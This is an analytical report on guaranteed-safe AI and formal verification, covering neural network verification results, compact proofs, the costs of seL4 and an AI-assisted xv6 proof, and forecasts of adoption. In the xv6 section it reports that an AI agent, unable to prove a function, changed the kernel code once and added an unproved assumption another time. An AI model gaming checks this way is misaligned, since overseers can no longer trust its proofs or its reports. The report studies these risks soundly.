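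They usually reply that safety requires much less than a full account of human values. *Safety First*, a later discussion of Dalrymple's second hypothesis, argues that ruling out actively harmful outcomes should be easier than making sure that AI does good. Kolly and Segerie report Dalrymple's example that people can protect their hearing by keeping sound below 80 decibels, without understanding music.

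Such simple rules also forbid useful things. Dalrymple suggested defining safety in terms of boundaries that an AI must not cross, such as the one around a person's body. In the notes to Kolly and Segerie's account, he concedes that this would probably keep the system from preventing deaths from cancer, because cancer is inside the boundary. The system could still protect people from violence and pandemics. A company selling medical AI would need a far more detailed specification, with exceptions for consent and treatment, and would have to get every exception right.

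Proponents therefore want to begin with properties that are easy to state. Tegmark and Omohundro give the examples of computers that nobody can log into without a valid password, and chips that work only in certain places or until a certain date. AI could help with harder specifications by proposing rules and finding cases where two versions of a rule give different results. People would still have to choose a version, and they may not agree. ARIA has funded work on how groups with different interests could choose an acceptable level of risk.

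### Keeping proofs valid

A proof about a machine also has to match the actual machine. Dickson asks how the buyer of a DNA machine with a safety proof could know that the circuits match the proof and that nobody has added a backdoor. Users of a chatbot on a remote server can't even tell which program is running. Dickson concludes that such guarantees would need continuous physical inspections, which AI companies are unlikely to accept.

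Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that erases its secret keys when it detects tampering, so that a modified device could no longer prove its identity, but they list a formal theory of tamper detection among the problems still to solve. Ammann also considers how to link a proof to a particular system unfinished research, and mentions cryptographic methods that could let a company prove something about its system without revealing how it works.

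An older objection is that theories of physics might change. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubted that a safety proof based on today's physics would still be relevant after the next revision. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that current theories are already accurate under ordinary conditions, and that the specification can require the system to stay within those conditions.

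Ordinary changes are probably a bigger threat, as they were for seL4's timing analysis. If someone installed a new wind farm on the island, the proof about the old grid would still be true, but it would no longer describe the grid that people use.

### Speed and ability

Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software but considers it uncompetitive as an alternative to generally capable AI. Most users would choose a system that can do almost anything over one that can do only what somebody has modelled.

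Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the cost would fall over time. A company has to repeat thorough safety tests for every new AI system, but it could reuse specifications and proof methods. Arm similarly checked eight processors against one manual. But the saving depends on each new AI system operating in the same environment as the last. If the island's next controller can also trade electricity with the mainland, the engineers need a model of the market.

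Proponents also expect to use the most capable AI available, relying on the proof checker to catch its mistakes. ARIA's decision to stop developing its own AI fits this view. But a checker can't make an AI do its best work, and can't detect omissions in a specification the AI helped write. Ammann accepts that the benefit depends on how reliable and well-intentioned the models are, and lists as an open question whether they will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

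Checking also takes time. Tegmark and Omohundro say that proof-carrying code would run at full speed because a computer could check each program once and remember the result. That works for a fixed program, but each new plan needs its own check. The island's verifier has up to an hour for each plan, while a self-driving car's would have a fraction of a second. The car's makers would therefore have to prove in advance that its controller is safe in every situation the model allows, and much of that controller may be a neural network.

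## Proofs about neural networks, 2017 to 2026

Researchers can prove some properties of small neural networks. The most common is local robustness, which means that no small change to a particular input changes the network's answer. If a network labels an image x₀ "stop sign", and ε is the largest change allowed to any pixel, the theorem is:

for every image x that differs from x₀ by at most ε at each pixel, the label of x is "stop sign"

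The specification is short because it doesn't have to define a stop sign. For the same reason, a network could label a stop sign "billboard" and still be robust for that image. The theorem also covers only images close to x₀, so a car would need a new proof for every frame from its camera.

### Bounds on a two-neuron network

Two artificial neurons, each of which replaces a negative sum of its weighted inputs with 0, are enough to calculate the absolute value of x:

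a = max(0, x)
b = max(0, −x)
y = a + b

Suppose the network raises an alarm when y is above 1.5, and we want to prove that it never does so for any x between −1 and 1. The simplest method calculates a range of possible values at each step of the network. Both a and b lie between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. This range is correct but too wide to rule out an alarm, because it allows for a and b both being 1, which would require x to be 1 and −1 at once.

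Better verifiers use straight lines to keep track of how each neuron depends on the input. For x between −1 and 1:

a ≤ (1 + x)/2
b ≤ (1 − x)/2

Adding the two lines cancels x and gives y ≤ 1, so the network never raises the alarm.

In larger networks the lines leave gaps too, and the gaps grow from layer to layer. If the bounds are too loose, the verifier picks a neuron and splits the problem into two cases, one where the neuron's sum is positive and one where it isn't. Here, x ≥ 0 makes b zero and y = x, while x < 0 makes a zero and y = −x. Once the sign of every neuron's sum is fixed, the network is a linear formula and the bounds are exact. But n neurons whose signs aren't fixed can produce 2^n cases, or about 2 × 10^90 for 300 neurons.

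In practice, many neurons never switch within a small region, so the verifier can skip them. Nobody knows how to avoid the worst case, though. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete. A logic puzzle, like the four conditions on p and q in the CakeML section, can be turned into a network. A verifier that was always fast would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, and most computer scientists believe that no algorithm can do that.

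### From 13,000 parameters to 138 million

Before 2017, specialised tools could handle a single layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Katz and colleagues' tool, Reluplex, proved properties of 45 networks with 300 neurons each. The networks were prototypes for ACAS Xu, a system that keeps unmanned aircraft from colliding. One property was that a network never reports "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close and on a collision course. This property is much broader than local robustness because it covers a whole class of dangerous situations. Proving it was feasible partly because each network has only five inputs.

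The original ACAS Xu checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools settled all 186 within about two minutes per check. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to the other 47.

AI companies rarely publish the sizes of their frontier systems, but Moonshot AI reported one trillion parameters for Kimi K2, an open-weight model from 2025. The last column of the table uses that figure for comparison. The 2026 results are from α,β-CROWN, the contest's winner.

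| Year | Networks | Parameters | Result | Gap to a trillion, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | ACAS Xu | 13,000 | several properties proved | 7.9 |
| 2026 | Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 of 200 proved | 7.1 |
| 2026 | CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 160 of 200 settled | 5.4 |
| 2026 | VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 proved | 3.9 |

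The last row overstates the field's progress. The VGG-16 test dates from 2022, so the contest's largest network has not grown in four years, and some of the test's 18 problems change only a single pixel. Parameter count is also a poor measure of difficulty when a network has few inputs. Several tools solved every problem about the contest's two-input networks, which had up to 67 million parameters.

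The vision transformers are a better guide because frontier language models are also transformers. The designers had to cut the vision transformers down to two or three layers to make verification practical. One other tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. Those results may have been right, but the designers had removed nearly all the problems with known counterexamples, so a tool that wrongly called everything robust would have lost very few points. ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the contest.

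*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) covers a larger model, GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. It certifies that small changes to the model's internal representation of a text don't change the predicted next word. But the method multiplies its error estimate by a safety factor chosen through testing, so its certificates are evidence of robustness rather than proofs. A factor of 1.5 produced some false certificates. A factor of 2 produced none in 450 tests on GPT-2 and a smaller model, but for one maximum size of change it reduced the share of GPT-2 cases certified from 54% to 40%.

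### What AI changed, and what it didn't

Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with Claude Code, came second in the contest. It settled 3,108 of the main track's 3,373 problems, compared with 3,164 for the winner, α,β-CROWN. AI has clearly reduced the work of building a verifier. But network verifiers already ran automatically, so AI could save much less human proof-writing than in a project like seL4. Verifying a network mainly takes computing time, and better code doesn't remove the exponential worst case. On a set of deliberately hard problems, Vibecheck solved 55% and α,β-CROWN 63%.

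These results also rest on a larger trusted base than the software proofs in earlier sections. The contest doesn't require tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check, as SAT solvers do, although Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal. Until then, users have to trust the verifier. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Rounding is another difficulty, because many verifiers model networks as using exact real numbers, while networks run on rounded ones.

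### The accuracy cost of provable networks

Developers can make a network easier to verify by calculating bounds during training and penalising the network when those bounds allow a wrong answer. This usually makes the network less accurate. In the table below, standard accuracy is the share of test images that a network labels correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that it labels correctly and for which there is a proof of local robustness.

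| Image set | Largest change per pixel | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 of the full range | 99.3% | 98.5% |
| MNIST | 0.3 of the full range | 98.9% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10 (ten kinds of object) | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet (200 kinds of object) | 1/255 | 41.9% | 28.4% |

The MNIST figures come from *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) and the others from Ladner and colleagues. The best ordinary networks exceed 99% accuracy on CIFAR-10, though they are much larger and are trained on extra images. Networks protected against changes of two brightness levels out of 255 are about 15 percentage points less accurate than these, and a third of the images still have no certificate. With protection against changes of eight levels, the gap is about 42 points.

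The loss in accuracy has been shrinking. For the two-level change, the distillation paper reports 67.5% standard and 56.0% certified accuracy for an older method that trains with simple ranges, compared with 79.2% and 65.1% for its own method.

Some certificates are missing because the verifier ran out of time. A wider CIFAR-10 network had higher standard accuracy, 85.4%, but a certified accuracy of only 60.3%. The verifier timed out on another 14.3% of the images, so the true figure could be as high as 74.6%. Across six networks and 60,000 images, 2,994 attempts reached the 1,000-second limit, using about 35 days of computing without an answer. A developer who retrained the networks would have to repeat the verification.

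Another approach avoids the search by limiting how sensitive the network can be. Suppose that changing the input by some amount never changes any label's score by more than L times that amount. If the winning label leads by a margin m, no change smaller than

m / (2L)

can alter the answer, because the leader's score falls by less than m/2 and the runner-up's rises by less than m/2. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain that such a certificate costs no more than running the network once. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes these methods as the best available for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, so the table's figures for that row are not the record.

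*LipNeXt* (2026) extends the approach to networks with a billion parameters, only three orders of magnitude below the yardstick. It improves on earlier certified accuracy for ImageNet, a large set of photographs, by 8% at a radius of 1. The radius limits the total change to the image, measured as a distance. Spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour photograph, a change of that size is less than one brightness level per colour value. For this narrow property, the main barrier is now getting a guarantee that covers more than tiny changes, rather than the size of the network.

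### Compact proofs of a small transformer

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried to prove how well a network performs across all its inputs. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four integers from 0 to 63. The models had about 8,300 parameters each and, on average, got 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs right.

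The obvious proof runs the model on every input. To find shorter proofs, Gross and colleagues worked out how the models did the task. A model gives each number a weight that grows by a factor of about 3.4 for every increase of 1, so a number that is larger by 5 gets nearly 500 times the weight. The model then copies the number with the most weight. Because of this structure, a proof only needs to check sequences with at most three different numbers. If the model gets the relevant ones right, it must also get sequences that mix more numbers right. Still shorter proofs replace parts of the model with approximations and assume the worst case for whatever the approximations leave out.

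| Proof | Operations needed to check it | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2^47, or 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 2^25, or 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also approximate parts of the model | 2^21, or 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five points lower. But a guarantee of 95.3% still allows nearly 800,000 wrong answers. A bound on average accuracy isn't enough if even one wrong answer could be catastrophic.

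The approximations also leave small errors with no known pattern. A hundred random errors of size 1, some positive and some negative, typically add up to about 10, but a proof that doesn't account for their signs has to allow for 100. When Gross and colleagues approximated several of the model's matrices separately, their bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error. This made the guarantee worthless, even for a model with one layer. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors cancel, and suggest that researchers may have to settle for estimates of typical behaviour.

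Later work has extended the method to other small models. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) covers networks that learned operations from abstract algebra, and reports guarantees close to the true accuracy for a substantial fraction of them. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies writing proofs by hand as the main bottleneck for larger models. It tries to build proofs from crosscoders, which automatically break a network's internal activity into simpler features, but part of the model still needs a better explanation before a formal proof is possible. AI could probably write the proofs, but it would still need a reason why the errors stay small. Without one, a proof could become as long as trying every input.

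### Checking outputs instead of weights

Compact proofs need a detailed account of how a network works, but the largest efforts to produce such an account have changed direction. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering towards more immediate problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar change at Anthropic on 3 December 2026. The team had long aimed to understand models' mechanisms fully, but this has proven difficult. It now favours work likely to help with safety within 18 months, such as monitoring a model's internal activity for problems that don't appear in its written reasoning.

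Most guaranteed-safe designs therefore check the network's outputs instead of proving anything about its weights. This is easier. For example, the contest included networks that predict how to run a power grid, and a verifier had to show that their predictions would stay close to the grid's limits for every demand within a given range. α,β-CROWN settled 68 of 69 such problems, but the largest network had only 680,000 parameters. A program can check a single plan by putting its numbers into the power-flow equations and comparing the results with the limits. This takes the same work whether the plan came from a small network or a frontier system, and the checker still works after the developer retrains the network.

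A proof about the weights would also need a property worth proving. One of the contest's tests concerns chatbots that should admit to being machines and avoid harmful medical advice. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a network with about 4,000 parameters sorts the lists into two classes. The verifier must show that the small network correctly classifies every list in a box around a sentence's rewordings. The best tools proved this for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662, though some counterexamples may not correspond to any real sentence. The proofs cover only the small network, not the language model that supplies its inputs.

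A small network can still be practical where there is no time to check outputs. In another of the contest's tests, networks with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters combine a controller, a model of the machine it controls and a rule for recognising safe states. The verifier has to show that a machine starting in any safe state within set limits will stay in a safe state. Three tools settled all 12 cases, proving six and refuting six. A car could use a controller like this as a backup while a much larger, unproved network does most of the driving, provided the backup takes over before the car leaves the states the proof covers.

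## When guaranteed-safe AI could compete with unverified systems

A proved backup controller is useful to a carmaker only if it is affordable and keeps up with the system it protects. The same is true of every other form of guaranteed-safe AI. seL4 has the most complete cost records of any verified system, so its figures are useful for testing how cheaper proofs and cheaper code would change the cost ratio.

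### seL4's costs with cheap proofs and cheap code

seL4 took 2.2 person-years to build, 0.5 to specify and 20 to prove, including tools. Suppose that building becomes b times cheaper, specification s times and proof p times. Leaving out upkeep, the cost ratio is then

R = 1 + b × (0.5/s + 20/p) / 2.2

The table gives the work in person-years, and prices the extra work at the $300,000 per person-year assumed earlier.

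| Assumption | Build | Specification | Proof and tools | Cost ratio | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 figures | 2.2 | 0.5 | 20 | 10.3 | $6.2 million |
| Proof 100 times cheaper | 2.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.3 | $210,000 |
| Proof 100 times cheaper, coding 10 times | 0.22 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 4.2 | $210,000 |
| Proof free, coding 10 times cheaper | 0.22 | 0.5 | 0 | 3.3 | $150,000 |
| Proof and coding both 100 times cheaper | 0.022 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 33 | $210,000 |
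| Proof 100 times cheaper, coding and specification 10 times | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 2.1 | $75,000 |

If proofs alone became cheaper, the overhead of verification would nearly vanish. But cheaper coding makes the same overhead larger relative to the cost of an unverified system. In the medical pump example, if coding also becomes ten times cheaper, the extra cost stays at $210,000 but the ratio of verified to unverified cost rises from 1.3 to 4.2. Even free proofs would only lower the ratio to 3.3. With proofs 100 times cheaper, specification would have to become 25 times cheaper to lower the ratio to 2.

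Even where the extra cost is acceptable, delay could be a problem. One person would need six months to write the specification, while a competitor could finish an unverified kernel in under three months.

An AI system that acts in the physical world would also need a world model. Suppose this model made the specification ten times as large without adding any code. Under the square law, the proof would be 100 times as large, which would cancel the whole saving on proof. The extra cost would be about $4.8 million and the ratio 74.

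In recent measurements, adding verification multiplied the total work by 2 to 3. *SWE-Proof* (2026) tested AI agents on real software issues with Nagini, an automated prover for Python. Agents that only fixed an issue read about 200,000 tokens per attempt, while agents that also wrote a specification and proved the fix read 438,000, or 2.2 times as many. When the researchers supplied the specification, requiring a proof changed the cost by less than 6%. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that verifying the mathematics behind the VEIL system took one to two times as long as writing the paper about it, so the paper and the verification together took two to three times as long as the paper alone.

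### A second kernel, proved with AI

The project most like a repeat of seL4 is a proof of xv6, a small Unix-like kernel used for teaching. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) describe using Claude Code to verify its 6,657 lines of C and assembly in 102 days. If both worked on it full-time, the proof took 0.56 person-years, or 0.08 person-years per thousand lines. seL4 took about 30 times as much work per line, including work on tools.

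The main xv6 theorem guarantees that if a user types "echo hello world", the screen can show only "hello world" or one of a few listed errors. The proof required modeling several processor cores, address translation, interrupts, a disk and sudden power failures. seL4's proofs leave out or assume much of this. However, the xv6 theorem doesn't guarantee that the machine ever responds or that one program can't spy on another. seL4's confidentiality proof does cover spying that doesn't rely on timing.

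The AI subscriptions cost less than $3,000, but that probably understates the cost of the computing. The agents read 171.8 billion tokens from a cache, which would cost about $86,000 at an assumed price of $0.50 per million. That is still only about the cost of 0.3 person-years of labour.

COCOMO predicts about 1.5 person-years for an ordinary program of this size, so the cost ratio is about 1.4, excluding computing costs. If AI had also made the kernel ten times cheaper to write, the ratio would be 4.8, close to the 4.2 calculated for seL4.

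The researchers still did a lot of the thinking. They typed 6,058 prompts, about three times as much text as their paper, and decided how to divide the proof into parts. They also had to watch for cheating. When an agent couldn't prove one function correct, it once changed the kernel's code and another time added an unproved assumption. The function could not be proved correct because of a bug elsewhere. Readers of the main theorem have to trust 4,627 lines of definitions, plus the standard RISC-V model. At 50 lines an hour, those lines would take 93 hours to read, compared with 133 for the kernel itself.

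### How many tasks have a specification

A low cost ratio doesn't help if nobody can write the specification. *Proofs Are Going to Get Cheap* (2026), a summary of a talk by a principal at Galois, lists cryptography, kernels, compilers and cloud services as good candidates. It suggests that browsers, word processors and self-driving cars may be impossible to specify. For many programs, the code is the only complete description of what they should do.

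Nobody seems to have measured what share of valuable AI work has a usable specification. Even a high share would leave a general product at a disadvantage, because each customer uses it for many things. Suppose that 80% of tasks can be specified and a customer needs ten unrelated kinds. The chance that the guaranteed system can do all ten is

0.8^10 ≈ 11%

The other 89% of customers would need an unverified system as well, and might then use it for everything. A product built for one task doesn't have this problem, so guaranteed controllers could compete with unverified systems more easily than guaranteed assistants could.

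### What it costs to check each action

Checks can also slow a system down or stop it from doing useful things. If an agent takes 30 seconds per action and a check adds three, each action takes 10% longer, which few users would mind.

Wrong rejections could do more damage. A verifier rejects an action when it can't prove that the action is safe, and many such actions are harmless. If it wrongly rejects a fraction f of actions, an agent completes n actions without interruption with probability

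(1 − f)^n

With f at 1%, an agent would complete a 100-step task without interruption only 37% of the time. With f at 0.1%, it would do so 90% of the time. Developers can also check fewer actions, if someone can identify the ones that could do harm, such as spending money or deleting files. If only five of the 100 steps needed checking, the agent would finish without interruption 95% of the time even with f at 1%.

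### Proof repair between model releases

References to Claude Opus give a rough idea of how often frontier systems change. *Proofs Are Going to Get Cheap* mentions version 4.6. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) used 4.7 in *Verified but Vacuous*, and Ye and colleagues tested 4.8. By 30 September, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, were discussing work done with 5.5. That is at least four versions in nine months, or about one every ten weeks.

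The xv6 proof took 102 days, but later repairs were quick. The proofs depend on the exact position of every instruction, so any change to the kernel breaks many of them. Kaashoek and Zeldovich updated the kernel 26 times during the project. The typical update took 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts. The slowest took 12.2 hours, because the specification changed along with the code. By contrast, when seL4's developers added single-use reply capabilities, they spent about a person-year repairing proofs.

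A proof about the software around an AI model should therefore still hold after a new release, as long as it doesn't depend on the model's weights. Developers would probably have to redo a proof about the weights themselves, because retraining can change all of them.

### From first proof to routine use

Verified systems have taken anywhere from a few months to 18 years to reach routine or certified use:

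| Proof | First result | Routine or certified use | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel's floating-point circuits | 1996 | by 2009, replacing many tests of the Core i7 | up to 13 years |
| Airbus's unit proofs | 2002 | by 2019, for all new in-house avionics software | up to 17 years |
| CompCert | 2008 | 2026, in certified avionics | 18 years |
| HACL* | 2017 | 2017, in Firefox | under a year |

Mozilla adopted HACL* quickly because it could replace individual functions with ones that were as fast or faster, and it didn't need a regulator's approval. Verified software isn't always so easy to adopt. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* gives the example of miTLS, a verified implementation of the protocol that protects web connections. Researchers developed it over ten years, but few people use it. Developers would have to rewrite programs built for OpenSSL, the popular alternative,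 because miTLS offers a different set of functions.

AI could do that rewriting and shorten the proof work in the other three cases. It can't do much to shorten the time an authority takes to accept a new kind of evidence, or the decades an aircraft computer stays in service. A lag of about a year therefore seems realistic for unregulated software that fits into existing products. Ten years or more is realistic where a regulator has to approve the proof.

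### The case for an earlier date

The strongest argument for earlier dates is that AI is getting better at writing specifications too. *Specula* (2026) describes agents that write formal models of existing software and search them for behaviour that breaks the rules. Across 48 systems, checking took a median of 3.7 hours and $57 per system, whereas experts can spend months writing such models by hand. This search finds bugs without proving that the code is correct, but it targets the cost of specification, which keeps the ratio high. If AI made specification ten times cheaper, seL4's ratio would fall from 4.2 to 2.1.

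AI can also help to build world models, at least of machines. For xv6, Kaashoek and Zeldovich compared their model with three reference systems in 77 tests and found 35 discrepancies. For example, their model assumed that the disk handled requests in order, while one of the reference systems could reorder them. They could find and fix this mistake because they had reference systems to test against. Engineers can similarly check a model of a power grid against years of measurements, but nobody can run repeated tests on how a society would react to an AI system's advice.

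Cyberattacks make proofs more valuable. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* reports that Mozilla used AI to find and fix 423 security bugs in Firefox in a month, more than in the previous 15 months combined. Attackers can also use AI to find bugs. Galois sells verification, so it has an interest in this argument, but Anthropic also says that standard defences are no longer sufficient.

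Cheap proofs and more frequent attacks together make verification more likely to pay for itself. If a serious flaw in a kernel would cost its owner $10 million, a proof at the 2009 extra cost of $6.2 million would have to reduce the chance of that loss by 62 percentage points to break even. At $210,000, it would have to reduce it by only 2.1 points.

Governments could also require proofs, which would remove the competition from cheaper unverified systems. A requirement to prove the software that controls an AI agent's permissions might cost developers little. To require proof that a system won't cause broad harm, lawmakers would first have to define what developers must prove. A slowdown in AI development would leave more time for proofs between releases, but developers would still need that definition.

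### The case for a later date

AI-written specifications can be empty. Vempaty and colleagues rebuilt a published system in which Claude writes code in Dafny and the prover checks it. On a set of simple programming tasks, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs. But 94.7% of the accepted programs stated no condition that the output had to meet, so the prover checked little beyond matters such as whether the program stops. Only 1.9% referred to a rule in a separate specification.

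The system was not prompted to write such conditions, so this is mainly a warning about how people report results. A second system's results are more worrying. Vempaty and colleagues designed it so that every proof referred to a separate specification, but between 11% and 15% of its verified programs still failed hidden tests. Some of those failures may have other causes, but weak specifications are the most obvious explanation.

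Automatic proof could make specifications worse. *Proofs Are Going to Get Cheap* reports an audience member's comment at the talk that people improve a specification by working on its proof. If the proof is suspiciously easy, the specification is probably too weak. Someone who receives only a finished proof may never notice the weakness. Succinct's team found most of the mistakes in its project only after building a tool for reviewing the definitions.

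Important code also remains unproved. The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* says its automatic tool has to skip more than 9,600 generic functions, which work on many types of data. Nobody has yet solved the contest's challenges about data that threads share without locks. The xv6 proof covers several cores, but its model excludes some unusual orders in which real processors can read and write memory.

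Galois' *Formal Verification Benchmarks Are the Key to Ironclad Software Infrastructure* lists invariants, proof repair and long tasks among the things that are still hard for AI models. The quick xv6 repairs suggest that proof repair is already less of a problem when experts set up the project. Failure can still be expensive. In Ye and colleagues' tests, a project typically cost $43 when GPT-5.5 finished it and $53 when it didn't.

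### Four kinds of guaranteed-safe AI

The dates and probabilities below are estimates based on the evidence above, not published forecasts. Each range starts with the earliest likely year, and each probability is the chance that the approach is competitive by the end of its range.

| Approach | Range | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Proved software around a model | 2027–2029 | 75% |
| A checked AI controller in a well-modelled domain | 2028–2033 | 55% |
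| A general assistant with a guarantee against broad harm | 2031–2036 | 7% |
| Proofs about the weights of a frontier model | 2031–2036 | 4% |

**Verified software around a model.** A frontier system runs inside verified software that limits what the system can do. A typical theorem would be that no payment leaves a company's account unless the recipient is on an approved list and the amount is below a set limit. This approach counts as competitive if a leading AI developer routinely runs its systems this way without losing customers because of it.

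The specification is short, the theorem doesn't depend on the model's weights, and the xv6 project shows that agents can repair such proofs within hours. No regulator has to approve it first. The main doubt is whether developers will bother, since ordinary permission software is already cheap and familiar. The guarantee also wouldn't stop the system from giving dangerous advice or paying an approved supplier for something harmful.

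*Proofs Are Going to Get Cheap* describes a much more ambitious version, with proofs for every layer from the agent's permissions through Linux down to the processor. A system with all of these proofs is unlikely by 2029. A developer could avoid verifying all of Linux by using a small verified kernel instead, or by verifying only a protective core, as SeKVM's developers did.

If a leading developer published such a theorem and kept the proof valid through a year of releases, the estimate should rise to about 90%. If, at the end of 2028, proved permission software existed only in demonstrations, the estimate should fall to about 40%.

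Guaranteed-safe AI could compete as a checked controller in a well-modelled domain, such as the island's power planner. AI proposes each plan, and a checker that has been proved correct tests it against a world model. Such a controller is competitive if buyers in at least one commercial field choose it over an unverified one, or have to use it at a cost they can bear.

The checker doesn't need a new proof when the AI improves, and engineers already have good models of some grids, factories and warehouses, though they would have to keep those models accurate. The estimate is for uses that don't need a new kind of certification. For aircraft and medical devices, the adoption record suggests a probability of only about 15% by 2036.

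ARIA's programme will provide evidence by late 2027. The estimate should rise to about 75% if a controller from the programme or elsewhere runs a real facility for a year and the operators publish how often the model was wrong. It should fall to about 40% if the programme ends with no working example outside cybersecurity.

**A general assistant with a guarantee against broad harm** would do most of what an ordinary frontier system does, with a proved limit on the chance that it causes serious harm of any kind. Cheaper proofs would hardly help developers define harm or predict what people will do with an answer, and most people would avoid an assistant that withheld too many useful answers.

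AI could change a lot in ten years, so the probability shouldn't be set any lower. A much more capable system might find definitions of harm that people accept, or models of human behaviour that nobody can build today. The clearest sign of such progress would be several independent teams writing specifications of harm that classified unfamiliar cases the same way and still allowed most useful answers. That would justify raising the estimate to about 20%.

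A useful theorem about **the weights of a frontier model** would cover a whole class of inputs, unlike the proofs about tiny changes to one image. It would also need a specification. If the property is broad, such as never helping with a biological weapon, it runs into the same problem as the general assistant. If it is narrow, such as never revealing a particular password, a simple output filter can usually guarantee it with far less work. Proofs about weights are therefore most valuable for properties that no output check can cover, such as the absence of a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour, but these properties are hard to define.

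Developers would also need a new proof about every ten weeks. Still, AI may find a kind of network that is both capable and easy to reason about. A proof about a whole class of inputs for a billion-parameter language model would raise the estimate to about 15%, if developers could redo it within weeks of retraining.

### Published forecasts

Most published forecasts are about verified software in general, which is closest to the first of these approaches. In December 2025, Kleppmann predicted that AI would make formal verification mainstream. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, judged that this had happened by November 2026, but also wrote that hearing a system is verified does not inspire much confidence that it is correct. Keles expects people to build future technology around verifiable components, which is consistent with a high probability for proved software around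 a model.

Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, argues that once writing code is extremely fast, all future gains will come from making sure that it is correct. Hickey's view that proof is no longer an overhead may hold for one person directing many agents, but proof will still be an extra cost for a company that is content to release unproved code. Experts in this field have been too optimistic before. In 2016, Heiser forecast that verified software would match ordinary software in cost within a few years.

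*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* gives the most explicit numbers. It assumes that proof effort grows with the square of the amount of code, and starts from 20 person-years for 10,000 lines of seL4:

effort = 20 × (lines / 10,000)²

It considers a speed-up of 3 to 10 times from AI most plausible over the next few years, unless there is a major push. On that basis, it considers only projects well below 500,000 lines feasible. Its formula gives 8.9 person-years for a kernel of xv6's size. Kaashoek and Zeldovich needed about 0.56 person-years, already a speed-up of about 16 times, although their theorem differs from seL4's.

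The assumption about the square now matters more than the speed-up. The table starts from the human effort for xv6 and compares two ways in which it could grow:

| Lines of code | Person-years if effort grows in proportion | Person-years if it grows with the square |
|---|---|---|
| 6,657 (xv6) | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 100,000 | 8.4 | 126 |
| 156,000 (SQLite, a widely used database) | 13 | 310 |
| 40 million (Linux) | 3,400 | 20 million |

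The square law comes from proofs written by people, and nobody has tested it on proofs written by AI. *Specula* found that its costs followed a system's complexity more closely than its size, though it wasn't writing proofs. A full proof of a 100,000-line program, with the human hours recorded, would show which column is more accurate.
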